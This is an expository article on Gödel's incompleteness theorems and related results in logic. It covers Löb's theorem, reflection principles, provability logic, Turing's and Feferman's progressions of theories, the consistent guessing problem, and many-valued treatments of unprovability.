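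Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second theorem. Let T + ¬φ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent, and T can prove this equivalence. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ and therefore, by the equivalence, its own consistency. By the second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

### Reflection and self-trust

People who use PA normally accept that whatever PA proves is true. For a theory T, the reflection principle expresses this as the sentences Prov_T(φ) → φ, one for each sentence φ. If T is sound, all these sentences are true. But by Löb's theorem, if T meets the derivability conditions, it proves Prov_T(φ) → φ only when it proves φ, and then the implication is trivial. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture.

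The difficulty does not arise for a proof that is already written down. For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, T proves φ. If it does not, T can check that and refute the first half of the implication. But T lacks a single proof that covers every n. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle for programs that rewrite themselves, because a reasoner based on T has to rely on proofs it has not seen, such as those that a later version of the same program will find.

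We can add all the reflection sentences for T to T as axioms. The new theory proves Con(T), but it has its own provability formula and its own reflection sentences, and Löb's theorem applies to those. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel argued that nobody can consistently claim both to perceive with certainty that all the axioms and rules of some well-defined system are correct and to believe that the system contains all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

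Löb's theorem also shows how provability differs from truth. Suppose there were a formula W such that T proved W(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Then W would satisfy D1, D2 and D3, so Löb's proof would work for W in place of Prov_T. Since T would prove W(φ) → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ. A consistent T therefore has no such formula. This is a version of Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

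### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

Let U be PA with ¬Con(PA) as an extra axiom. PA proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent, so U is the same theory as PA with ¬G added, discussed under the first theorem. U is consistent if PA is, yet it proves ¬Con(U), because the extra axiom means that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and U proves that every proof in PA is also a proof in U.

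If PA is consistent, what U proves about itself is false, but no contradiction follows, because in every model of U the number that codes the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is nonstandard. U can therefore prove a false sentence which states that some number passes a mechanical check. Every Π1 sentence that U proves is still true, because a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic refutes any false Π1 sentence by checking a counterexample.

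For U, Löb's theorem follows without the twelve-line proof. U proves its own inconsistency, so it proves Prov_U(φ) for every φ. If it also proves Prov_U(φ) → φ, then it proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, U even refutes the implication, since it proves both Prov_U(0 = 1) and 0 ≠ 1.

### What a consistency proof inside T would be worth

A proof of Con(T) in T would not show that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T). Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, so we could infer its truth from the proof if we already knew that T was consistent, but that is what we wanted to find out.

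If T meets the derivability conditions, then by the second theorem a proof of Con(T) in T would show that T is inconsistent. The derivations above would turn that proof into a proof of 0 = 1. So the theorem does not take away any reassurance that a proof inside T could have given.

The second incompleteness theorem rules out some consistency proofs that would have been useful. Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories such as set theory in a much weaker theory that deals only with finite objects, such as written proofs. People who doubted set theory could still have trusted the weaker theory. But if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), and neither does PA, because ZFC proves everything PA proves. A theory stronger than ZFC might prove Con(ZFC), but that proof would hardly convince someone who doubts ZFC.

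Detlefsen has long argued that philosophers read too much into the theorem. *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem* criticises its most widespread interpretations, both the sceptical ones and the one that uses it against Hilbert's programme, and Detlefsen sees little hope of repairing them. Salehi takes up a related point from a later paper of Detlefsen's, that the usual conditions make T both the theory that proves facts about provability and the theory those facts are about. Hilbert's programme needs to keep these roles apart. Salehi therefore favours conditions in which a fixed theory such as PA proves the facts about provability in T. His version of D1 states that if T proves φ, then PA proves Prov_T(φ).

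The second theorem concerns only what T derives, so it also does not rule out convincing consistency proofs outside T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians can argue conclusively for the consistency of many theories by other means.

### The logic of provability

The derivations above use hardly any arithmetic once the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3 are in place. Logicians have collected the laws that □ obeys into a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It has the laws of ordinary propositional logic and two further axioms, for all formulas A and B:

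```
□(A → B) → (□A → □B)
□(□A → A) → □A
```

Its rules let one infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. The first axiom is D2. The second is the version of Löb's theorem that T itself can prove. D3 follows from both axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the second axiom first appeared in this form in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic.

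Substituting ⊥ for A in the second axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Read in T, this is the second incompleteness theorem: if T proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent. So T proves the second theorem about itself. Adding □A → A as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. With ⊥ for A, the new axiom is □⊥ → ⊥. The rules then give □(□⊥ → ⊥), the second axiom gives □⊥, and ⊥ follows from □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥.

Replacing the letters of a GL formula with sentences of arithmetic, and reading □ as provability in PA, turns the formula into a sentence of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence produced this way. To show that GL is strong enough to prove all such formulas, he started from a formula that GL does not prove, which must fail in some finite tree of "possible worlds". He then found arithmetical sentences that imitate the tree and used them to produce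 a sentence that PA does not prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Solovay's result is significant because a program can decide which formulas GL proves, while no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

GL also makes it possible to eliminate a good deal of self-reference. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if a sentence refers to itself only inside □, then it is equivalent to a formula with no self-reference, and an algorithm finds that formula. Some examples:

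| T proves that the sentence is equivalent to | The sentence is then equivalent in T to |
|---|---|
| its own unprovability | Con(T) |
| its own provability | 0 = 0 |
| the provability of its negation | ¬Con(T) |

The first row means that all Gödel sentences of T are equivalent in T, however one constructs them. It does not cover Rosser's sentence, because that sentence compares the sizes of two proofs' codes, and GL cannot express such a comparison.

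## Rules that let a system reason about its own proofs

If T proves φ, then by the derivability conditions it also proves Prov_T(φ). The conditions don't allow the reverse step from Prov_T(φ) to φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ only when it already proves φ. The designer of a reasoning program could still add the reverse step as a rule or an axiom.

A meta-inference, such as D1, is a step from a fact about what a system proves to a claim made within a system. Some meta-inferences go from the provability of a sentence to the sentence itself, and the table lists these from weakest to strongest.

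| Name | What it provides | What it adds to T |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reflection | for each particular n, "if n codes a proof of φ in T, then φ" | nothing |
| Reflection rule | from a proof of Prov_T(φ), infer φ | nothing, if T is 1-consistent |
| Reflection scheme | the axiom Prov_T(φ) → φ, for every φ | Con(T) and more |

### Explicit reflection

Explicit reflection concerns a single text that a program can check. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) credits Gödel with noticing that T proves every instance of explicit reflection. As explained under Löb's theorem, either n codes a proof of φ and T proves φ, or n codes no such proof and T can check that it doesn't.

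Neither case assumes that T is consistent or sound, so PA + ¬Con(PA), a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, also proves every instance. For each particular number, it proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory, but it also proves that some number does.

A program that uses explicit reflection checks that a text is a valid proof and then asserts its last line. This adds no new theorems, because the text was already a proof of that line.

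The argument is simple enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves that, for every n and every φ, T proves the corresponding instance. PA therefore proves "for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which is the form of Sergei Artemov's selector proofs of consistency. Con(PA) is the same sentence without the words "PA proves that", and PA cannot derive it from the longer sentence.

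### The reflection rule

The reflection rule lets a program assert φ once it has a T-proof of Prov_T(φ), even without a proof of φ itself. If T is 1-consistent, Prov_T(φ) is then true, so φ has a proof that the program could have found by searching. The rule may save a long search, but it adds no new theorems. For the same reason, a 1-consistent T proves, for each particular n, "if n codes a proof of Prov_T(φ), then φ". Gadsby takes this result from Nogina.

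Adding the rule to PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but not 1-consistent, makes it inconsistent. This theory proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1, so the rule lets it derive 0 = 1.

So far the rule covers only proofs in T, and those proofs do not use the rule. A program that reads its whole source code will find the rule there as well, and its designer might want the rule to cover every proof the program can produce. Let R be PA with the rule "from Prov_R(φ), infer φ". R's proof checker must contain a description of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. But R is inconsistent, because the following works for any sentence φ:

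1. R proves Prov_R(Prov_R(φ)) → Prov_R(φ), since the rule turns any proof of Prov_R(φ) into a proof of φ with one more line.
2. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Prov_R(φ), R proves Prov_R(φ).
3. By the rule, R proves φ.

If PA is 1-consistent, PA also proves φ whenever it proves Prov_PA(φ). But PA has no general proof of this fact about itself. If it proved the case where φ is 0 = 1, it would also prove its own inconsistency, by Löb's theorem. R can prove the corresponding fact about itself by inspecting its checker, which is enough to make R inconsistent.

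### The reflection scheme

For a sound theory T, adding the axiom Prov_T(φ) → φ for every sentence φ gives a stronger theory than adding Con(T). Con(T) is equivalent to the scheme restricted to Π1 sentences, because if T proved a false Π1 sentence, it would also refute that sentence by checking a counterexample. Other sentences add strength. For example, let T be PA and let φ be ¬Con(PA). The axiom is then that if PA proves ¬Con(PA), PA is inconsistent. The scheme also gives Con(PA), so PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). The scheme therefore proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which PA + Con(PA) cannot prove.

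Logicians call this scheme local reflection, to distinguish it from uniform reflection, which has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

PA proves that, for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. As shown above, PA cannot remove the second "PA proves that". Uniform reflection for PA removes it, which gives Con(PA). The rule lets a reasoner combine infinitely many separate proofs into one general statement, provided the reasoner can prove that all of them exist.

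### A system that asserts its own consistency

Adding a reflection scheme to T creates a new theory that, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A designer might hope to avoid adding one scheme after another by using a system S whose axioms are those of PA plus "S, including this axiom, is consistent".

Kleene's recursion theorem makes this apparently circular definition precise. For any program text p, let Con(p) be the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms that p prints". A program can take any text p and print Con(p), followed by the axioms of PA one after another. By the recursion theorem, some program z does this with its own text as p. S is the system whose axioms z prints, and Con(z) is the axiom it adds to PA.

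S proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom. S also contains PA, and a program can check S's proofs, so the second incompleteness theorem applies and S is inconsistent.

Let A be the axiom that S is consistent, where S is PA + A. PA proves that S is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬A. Since ¬A states that S is inconsistent, PA proves that ¬A is equivalent to Prov_PA(¬A). So ¬A is equivalent to its own provability, like the sentences Henkin asked about in 1952, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. A program that reasons in PA can therefore prove that A is false before adding it to its axioms.

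### Vouching only for what lies below

The axiom Con(PA) is harmless if PA is sound, although it looks much like A. Con(PA) concerns a theory that does not include it. Repeating the step gives a staircase of theories:

```
F0 = PA
F1 = F0 + Con(F0)
F2 = F1 + Con(F1)
and so on
```

If PA is sound, then F0 is consistent, so the new axiom of F1 is true. All the axioms of F1 are then true, so F1 is consistent, and the same reasoning continues up the staircase. Consistency of the starting theory alone would not be enough. If the staircase starts from PA + ¬Con(PA), the next theory is inconsistent, because it asserts the consistency of a theory that proves its own inconsistency.

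Each step up the staircase proves something new about ordinary programs. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson (2011) notes that F1 can prove that a machine searching F0 for a proof of 0 = 1 runs for ever, but that proving the same about the corresponding machine for F1 requires F2. He adds in the comments that PA + Con(PA) should not reassure anyone who doubts that PA is sound, while anyone who accepts PA as sound has to accept every theory on the staircase. Franzén (2000), in *Godel ad infinitum*, sees this as the puzzle of why mathematical knowledge seems inexhaustible, because any theory we recognise as sound has a stronger extension that we also recognise as sound.

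The sequence F0, F1, F2 and so on can be extended past the finite steps. Let F_ω contain the axioms of all these theories. A program can list these axioms, so F_ω is a formal system, and if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(F_ω). Adding Con(F_ω) as an axiom gives F_ω+1, and the process continues.

The subscripts are now ordinals, which extend counting past the natural numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the natural numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2. The ordinals ω² and ω³ come later, and ω^ω comes after all the finite powers of ω. Ordinals measure the length of well-orders, which are linear orders with no infinite descending sequence. This condition keeps the hierarchy of theories sound, because each theory then depends only on lower ones and any path down reaches PA after finitely many steps.

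### Turing's ordinal logics

In 1939 Alan Turing published a study of such sequences of theories, which he called ordinal logics and had worked out for his doctorate at Princeton. He wanted to know whether they overcome incompleteness. Specifically, he asked whether, for every program M that never halts, the theory at some ordinal proves that M never halts. Such claims in effect cover all true Π1 sentences, since each Π1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a search for a counterexample never ends.

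Turing proved that the answer is yes, and that ω + 1 is always far enough. The proof depends on how one specifies F_ω. The sentence Con(F_ω) must describe infinitely many axioms, and it does so through a program that prints them. Different programs can print the same axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that they do. Aaronson gives the proof with a program P that knows its own code. The version here prints PA's axioms inside the loop, because there are infinitely many of them:

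```
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    print the next axiom of PA
    if M halts within t steps, print Con(P)
    otherwise, print Con(F_t)
```

If M never halts, P prints exactly the axioms of F_ω, so P correctly describes that theory. If M halts, P prints Con(P), so the theory whose axioms P prints has its own consistency as an axiom, like S above, and is inconsistent. PA can prove this, and therefore also proves that if the theory of P is consistent, M never halts. When P is used to describe F_ω, the axiom Con(F_ω) is the sentence Con(P), so F_ω+1 proves that M never halts.

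The proof does not use Con(F0), Con(F1) or the other axioms below ω. Franzén (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, objects to accounts that suggest otherwise, such as Stewart Shapiro's description of the theorem as an astounding result about iterating Gödel's construction. Franzén explains that the sequence of theories has to reach ω only because Turing's definitions allow just one description of the axioms at each finite step, so an unusual description is impossible before then.

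Without that restriction, PA + Con(PA) is enough if we describe the axioms of PA in an unusual way. Take Goldbach's conjecture, and let Q be a program that prints the axioms of PA while it tests even numbers, and prints 0 = 1 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, Q prints only the axioms of PA, so "the axioms that Q prints are consistent" is one way to state that PA is consistent. That sentence implies Goldbach's conjecture, and PA can prove the implication. But believing that PA is consistent is not enough reason to add the sentence as an axiom. We would also have to know that Q never prints 0 = 1, which is Goldbach's conjecture again. Franzén regards Turing's construction as no more relevant to what we can know than this shortened version.

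In practice nobody uses a program like Q to describe PA. Franzén notes in the earlier message that PA, ZFC and the other theories logicians use have standard descriptions of their axioms, so it is clear which sentence expresses each theory's consistency. The problem arises when the staircase passes through infinitely many theories, because an arbitrary theory has no standard description of its axioms.

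### Feferman's theorem

Turing had also hoped to prove all true Π2 sentences, which state that for every number x there is a number y such that x and y pass a mechanical check. "This program halts on every input" is one example. At each step, his own sequences of theories added a restricted form of local reflection instead of Con(T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that even sequences that add full local reflection cannot prove some true Π2 sentences.

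The argument has the same two cases as the one for explicit reflection. Let T* be PA plus every true Π1 sentence. T* is not a formal system, because no program can list its axioms. Suppose T* proves everything provable at some stage, and consider a new axiom at the next stage, "if φ has a proof at the previous stage, then φ". If φ has such a proof, T* proves φ. If it has none, the statement that it has none is a true Π1 sentence, and so an axiom of T*. T* proves the new axiom in both cases, so no stage proves anything that T* does not.

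T* does not prove every true Π2 sentence. A program with an oracle for the halting problem could list the theorems of T*. It could also list the false Π2 sentences, since each has an x for which the search for y never ends. If T* proved every true Π2 sentence, the program could therefore decide all Π2 sentences. Turing's argument about the halting problem, repeated for programs with this oracle, rules that out.

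In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that if each step adds uniform reflection for the theories below it, then every true arithmetical sentence, however complicated, has a proof at some stage. In his construction, that stage is below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

Feferman's proof is notoriously hard. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much shorter one, which also shows how the truth of a sentence φ gets into the staircase:

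1. From φ, a program constructs a linear order L of natural numbers that is a well-order exactly when φ is true. To show that φ is false, one would need an infinite list of values that passes infinitely many checks. The finite lists that have not failed a check form a tree, and L puts the nodes of the tree in a line, so that an infinite branch becomes an infinite descent.
2. PA proves φ when we add induction along L, the principle that a property holds throughout L if it holds of each member whenever it holds of all the members below.
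3. A staircase of uniform reflection that follows L, with one more step on top, proves this induction principle. Suppose a theory on the staircase proves that, for every c below b, the previous theories prove induction up to c. Uniform reflection turns this into induction up to every c below b, which amounts to induction up to b. Löb's theorem then shows that the argument works for the whole of L without assuming that L is a well-order.

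Pakhomov and colleagues also bound how long the staircase needs to be, based on how many alternating quantifiers ("for every", "there is", "for every", ...) φ begins with. If φ is true and begins with 2n + 1 of them, the first being "for every", then a computable order of length ω^n + 1 is enough. This is close to optimal, since for n ≥ 1 some true sentence with only 2n alternating quantifiers has no proof along any computable order of length ω^n or less.

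Turing and Feferman used Kleene's O, a system of notations for ordinals, rather than arbitrary computable orders. In O, every notation for a limit such as ω includes a program that lists notations for smaller ordinals. With these notations the bound becomes ω^(n+1) + 1, which for n = 0 is Turing's ω + 1. The twin prime conjecture has two quantifiers: for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. If the conjecture is true, the case n = 1 applies, and some staircase of length ω² + 1 proves it. Stages below ω^ω are enough to prove all true arithmetical sentences, and no smaller ordinal is enough.

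Pakhomov and colleagues consider the existence of any such bound a negative result. If every arithmetical truth appears below ω^ω for a suitably chosen notation, we learn little about how hard a sentence is to prove from the stage at which its first proof appears. That stage is therefore not the measure of strength one might have hoped for.

### Choosing the notation

A reasoning program can't use Feferman's theorem to get around incompleteness by starting with PA and adding reflection until it proves every truth of arithmetic. The program would have to choose a notation for the ordinal that counts the reflection steps, and that choice already contains the information that the proof appears to supply.

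A program can use Turing's method to turn any Π1 sentence, true or false, into a candidate notation. If the sentence is false, M halts, P prints Con(P), and the resulting theory is inconsistent. A program that accepted every candidate would therefore prove 0 = 1. One that accepted exactly the candidates from true sentences would list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible. Pakhomov and colleagues likewise point out that no single notation can be good for all true Π1 sentences, because its theory would be a consistent formal system that proves them all.

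The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even simpler bad candidate. The recursion theorem supplies a program e that is supposed to list the stages below a limit, but the first stage it lists is the one just above that limit. The theory at the limit then includes the theory above it, which proves that the theory at the limit is consistent. The theory at the limit therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it another version of S, and both it and the theory above it are inconsistent.

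Feferman's theorem has the same difficulty. If φ is false, the order L in the proof by Pakhomov and colleagues is still computable, and PA can still prove that it is linear. But L then contains an infinite descending sequence, so there is no reason to trust a sequence of theories built along it. Knowing that L is a well-order amounts to knowing that φ is true.

Shapiro remarked that, by Feferman's theorem, anyone able to decide which numbers are notations in O could work out the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. Franzén agrees but says the theorem is not needed. Logicians already knew that deciding membership in O is at least as hard as deciding any arithmetical sentence, so someone with this ability could decide them all without using a progression of theories.

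A reasoner could instead fix one notation for each ordinal in advance and follow that single path. Feferman showed that some paths lead to proofs of every arithmetical truth, and in the same year he and Clifford Spector proved that others miss even some true Π1 sentences. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a complete path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, so following one doesn't help the reasoner find those truths.

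Logicians who want to compare theories avoid contrived notations. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, contrasts Turing's and Feferman's approach with that of Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, who start from one well-behaved order and iterate reflection along it. This iteration no longer proves every truth, but its length gives precise information about how strong one theory is relative to another.

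A program could also accept a notation only after an earlier theory on the staircase has proved that it is genuine. Logicians call the result an autonomous progression. In a second message titled *Progressions of theories*, Franzén (2003) argues that these staircases are the ones that matter for what we can know, because someone who accepts the starting theory has grounds to accept each later one. Turing's construction still distorts the ordinals, since a suitably chosen autonomous notation for ω + 1 can yield a proof of consistency for a theory much higher up a standard staircase. But a program can now make every choice itself by searching for the required proofs. Everything it proves then belongs to a single formal system, as with any fixed rule for adding axioms. If that system is consistent, no stage of the progression proves the system's Gödel sentence.

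## Adding "unprovable" as an answer or a truth value

If a program extends its theory by a fixed rule and stays consistent, there is always some sentence it never proves or refutes. Its designer could accept this and let the program answer "unprovable" when it cannot answer "true" or "false". That answer could mean that a search has found no proof, which any program can report. It could also mean that the program has proved that no proof exists, but a consistent T cannot prove this about its own proofs. Or it could be a third truth value, which requires a different logic.

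### Reporting a failed search

Suppose a program searches the proofs of T in order of length for a proof of φ or of ¬φ, and prints "no proof found" if it has found neither after a million steps. This output cannot lead to a contradiction. T can even confirm it, since checking every number below a given n settles whether any of them codes a proof of φ. But the output depends as much on the limit as on φ. The program prints the same message for PA's Gödel sentence, which has no proof in PA, and for a theorem whose shortest proof is slightly too long to reach in a million steps.

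Choosing a better limit on proof length would not help. If a program could compute, for each φ, a length within which φ has a proof if it has one at all, then searching up to that length would decide which sentences T proves. No program can decide this for a consistent T with enough arithmetic, and a short proof of this starts from a problem about guessing.

### The consistent guessing problem

Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, asks for a program g that reads the text of any program p and always stops with an answer, 1 or 0:

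- If p prints 1 and stops, g must answer 1.
- If p prints 0 and stops, g must answer 0.
- If p runs for ever, g may give either answer.

No program g solves this problem, although it looks easier than the halting problem because g never has to detect that a program runs for ever. Suppose g did solve it. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs g on q's own text and then prints the answer that g did not give. Since g always stops, so does q, and g's answer about q is wrong. Aaronson set the problem in a midterm exam, and at least half of the students solved it. He later learned from a reader that a 1967 textbook by Kleene contains much the same argument.

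A program that could decide which sentences a consistent T proves would solve the guessing problem. Given p, it would answer 1 if T proves "p prints 1", and 0 otherwise. If p prints 1, T proves this by following p's run step by step. If p prints 0 and stops, T proves the negation of "p prints 1", so a consistent T does not prove "p prints 1". No program can solve the guessing problem, so no program can decide which sentences a consistent T proves. Aaronson uses the same problem to prove Rosser's theorem. If T were complete and consistent, a search through its proofs would always find a proof of "p prints 1" or of its negation, which would also solve the guessing problem.

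Suppose g can also answer "don't know", always stops, and never gives a wrong numerical answer about a program that halts. Let q be a program that runs g on q's own text. If g gives a numerical answer, q prints the opposite, and if g answers "don't know", q prints 1. A numerical answer would be wrong, so g must answer "don't know", and q prints 1 and stops. Any such g must therefore answer "don't know" about some program that halts, even though anyone could find that program's output by running it. T also proves "q prints 1", so "don't know" cannot mean that the program runs forever or that T leaves the question undecided.

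Consistent guessing is nevertheless strictly easier than the halting problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves this with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose one program could solve the halting problem with the help of any oracle that guesses consistently, whatever the oracle answers about programs that run for ever.
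2. Any program that uses a halting oracle could then use a guessing oracle instead. To find out whether the original program halts, we could ask whether the new version halts with every consistent guessing oracle.
3. A halting oracle can answer that question. Write down a theory in propositional logic, with variables for the guessing oracle's answers and for the states the program might reach. This theory proves "the program halts" exactly when the program halts with every consistent guesser, and the halting oracle can determine whether a search for such a proof ends.
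4. A halting oracle would therefore settle every halting question about programs that use a halting oracle. Turing's argument, repeated for those programs, rules that out.

Answering every question without ever contradicting a finite computation thus requires less than knowing the truth, but no program can do it.

### No program lists the undecided sentences

A more cautious program need not answer every question. Let W be a program that runs for ever and prints a sentence only when it has established that T leaves the sentence undecided. If T is PA, for example, W could print every sentence that ZFC proves to be undecided in PA. If T is consistent and everything W prints is correct, W misses some undecided sentences, and we can construct one of them. By the recursion theorem, there is a program m that works as follows:

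```
run two searches side by side:
    go through T's proofs for one that proves or refutes "m prints 1"
    go through W's output for the sentence "m prints 1"
when either search succeeds, stop and
    print 0 if it found a proof
    print 1 if it found a refutation, or found the sentence in W's output
```

The first search works like the program N in the proof of the first theorem, and for the same reason it never succeeds if T is consistent. If m finds "m prints 1" in W's output, it prints 1, so T proves "m prints 1", and W's output wrongly included it as undecided. Therefore, if T is consistent and W is correct, m searches forever. In that case, T neither proves nor refutes "m prints 1", and W never prints it.

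We could add this sentence to W's output, but the resulting program would miss another sentence. So the undecided sentences are not computably enumerable. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) contrasts the theorems of PA, which a program can list, with the truths of arithmetic, which no arithmetical formula can even define. The sentences undecided in PA fall in between, since an arithmetical formula can define them but no program can list them.

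A program can list all the sentences that T proves or refutes. It could therefore mark every sentence "undecided" at the start and remove the mark when it finds a proof or a refutation. Each sentence's status changes at most once and is eventually correct, but there is no general way to tell whether a remaining mark will stay.

### Asserting that a sentence has no proof

Instead of reporting on a search, the program could assert ¬Prov_T(φ), the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof of φ in T. T proves that each such sentence implies Con(T), so a program that reasons in T and calls even one sentence unprovable in T implicitly asserts its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T therefore proves none of these sentences.

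T + Con(T) can prove that some sentences are unprovable, but only that they are unprovable in T. If T refutes φ, then T + Con(T) proves that φ has no proof in T, because a consistent theory does not prove what it refutes. It also proves that Rosser's sentence R is undecided in T, since Rosser's argument assumes only that T is consistent, and T can formalise that argument.

If T + Con(T) is consistent, it can prove that R is undecided in T, but it cannot prove the same of the Gödel sentence G. It proves that G has no proof in T, but G is undecided only if ¬G has no proof in T either. T proves that ¬G is equivalent to ¬Con(T), so ¬G is unprovable in T exactly when T + Con(T) is consistent. A consistent T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency, and it cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T + Con(T).

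Suppose we add every true sentence of the form ¬Prov_T(φ) to T as an axiom. If T is 1-consistent, these axioms would settle the halting problem. Let p be a program that never halts, and let σ be the sentence "p halts". T does not prove σ, so ¬Prov_T(σ) is one of the new axioms. T also proves σ → Prov_T(σ), because any halting run of p can be turned into a proof of σ. The enlarged theory therefore proves ¬σ, the statement that p never halts. This works for every such p, so no program can list the new axioms.

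Some software goes further and infers ¬φ from the lack of a proof of φ. The programming language Prolog does this when its search for a proof of φ ends without finding one. This is reasonable for a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run. In arithmetic, the rule would lead to a contradiction if T is consistent. Neither R nor ¬R would have a proof, so the rule would give both ¬R and ¬¬R.

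### A third truth value

Kleene introduced a three-valued logic in 1938 for computations that may never finish. A sentence is true, false or undefined, and "A or B" has these values:

| | B true | B undefined | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | true | true |
| A undefined | true | undefined | undefined |
| A false | true | undefined | false |

We can read the table as describing two computations running side by side. "A or B" is true as soon as one of them returns "true", even if the other never stops. "A and B" is false as soon as one returns "false", and true once both return "true". The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. "For every n, A(n)" is false if some instance is false, true if all instances are true, and otherwise undefined.

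In 1975 Saul Kripke used these tables to give a language its own word "true". At first, every sentence of the form "φ is true" is undefined, and the tables assign values to whatever they can. If φ has a value at one stage, "φ is true" gets the same value at the next. Giving a value to an undefined part never changes a value that the tables have already assigned, so sentences keep their values at later stages. The process continues through the ordinals until it reaches a fixed point, where nothing changes and "φ is true" always has the same value as φ.

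The Liar, "this sentence is false", never gets a value, because its value could only come from itself. "This sentence is true" also remains undefined in the fixed point that Kripke's process reaches, but it is true in some other fixed points and false in others.

But the Gödel sentence G is not "undefined". It is about addition and multiplication and does not contain the word "true", so Kripke's first stage already gives it an ordinary value, which is "true" if T is consistent. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) describes incompleteness as a difference between models of T, but an undecided sentence is still either true or false in each model, including the natural numbers.

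Kleene's tables give wrong results if the three values are "provable", "refutable" and "undecided". Suppose T is 1-consistent, so that G and ¬G are both undecided. "G or ¬G" is provable, because it is a law of classical logic. "G or G" is equivalent to G, so it is undecided. Both sentences join two undecided parts with "or", so no table can give the right value to both. Kleene's table makes both undecided, which is wrong for "G or ¬G".

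A larger finite number of values would not work either. Suppose PA had tables with k values, where the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, and the value of a sentence determines whether PA proves it. Take the consistency sentences Con(F0), Con(F1), Con(F2), ... from the staircase of theories above PA. If PA is sound, it does not prove any two of them equivalent. But among any k + 1 of them, at least two must have the same value. Call these A and B. Then "A if and only if B" has the same value as "A if and only if A", which PA proves. So PA also proves that A and B are equivalent, which is a contradiction. Gödel used the same idea in 1932 to show that no finite set of tables captures intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law "A or not A".

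Infinitely many values do work if we give two sentences the same value exactly when T proves them equivalent. But then φ has the same value as 0 = 0 exactly when T proves φ, so no program can decide in general whether two sentences have the same value.

Pawel Pawlowski and Rafal Urbaniak's *Many-valued logic of informal provability* (2018) instead allows a truth-table entry to contain more than one value. If A and B are both undecided, "A or B" may be undecided or provable, and "A and B" may be undecided or refutable. So "G or ¬G" can be provable while "G or G" is undecided. The table alone would also allow the opposite, so they add the condition that whatever follows classically from provable sentences is provable. "G or ¬G" must then be provable, and "G or G" cannot be, because G would then be provable too.

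They study informal proof, which mathematicians give without fixing a formal system, and they want to keep the principle that whatever has such a proof is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove every instance of that principle for its own provability formula. Their logic describes more accurately than Kleene's tables how provable and undecided sentences combine. But it separates "G or ¬G" from "G or G" through the added condition, which is classical logic. The tables also do not help a program find out which sentences are undecided.

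### A sentence about its own value

Let V be a program that assigns at most one of the values "true", "false" and "unprovable" to each sentence, where "unprovable" means that T has no proof of it. "V gives this sentence the value true" is arithmetical, so the diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that T proves equivalent to

V never gives D the value "true".

D is equivalent to the statement that V never labels D "true". If V labels D "unprovable", it never labels D "true", so D is true. T can prove that V gave this label by retracing V's run, so T can also prove D, and the label is wrong.

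The other labels are also wrong, because T can prove D in the same way if V labels it "false", and can refute D if V labels it "true". So if T is consistent and V never makes a mistake, V must leave D unlabeled. D is then true, because V never labels it "true". If V labels every theorem of T "true", D has no proof in T and is one of the undecided sentences that V fails to label.

This argument does not apply to Kripke's assignment of values, because no program computes it. In his language, "D is not true" is undefined whenever D is undefined. The Liar has no value, so it is not true, but we can only say so in a richer language. Kripke acknowledged this limitation.

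*Remarks on Primitive Regulation* (2026) reduces the problem to a few assumptions. Suppose that a system never accepts both a sentence and its negation, accepts B whenever it accepts A and "if A then B", and accepts that some sentence is equivalent to its own negation. If it accepted either that sentence or its negation, it would have to accept the other too, so it can accept neither. Requiring it to accept one of them therefore leads to a contradiction, and a logic that permits such sentences must give up this requirement at least for those sentences.

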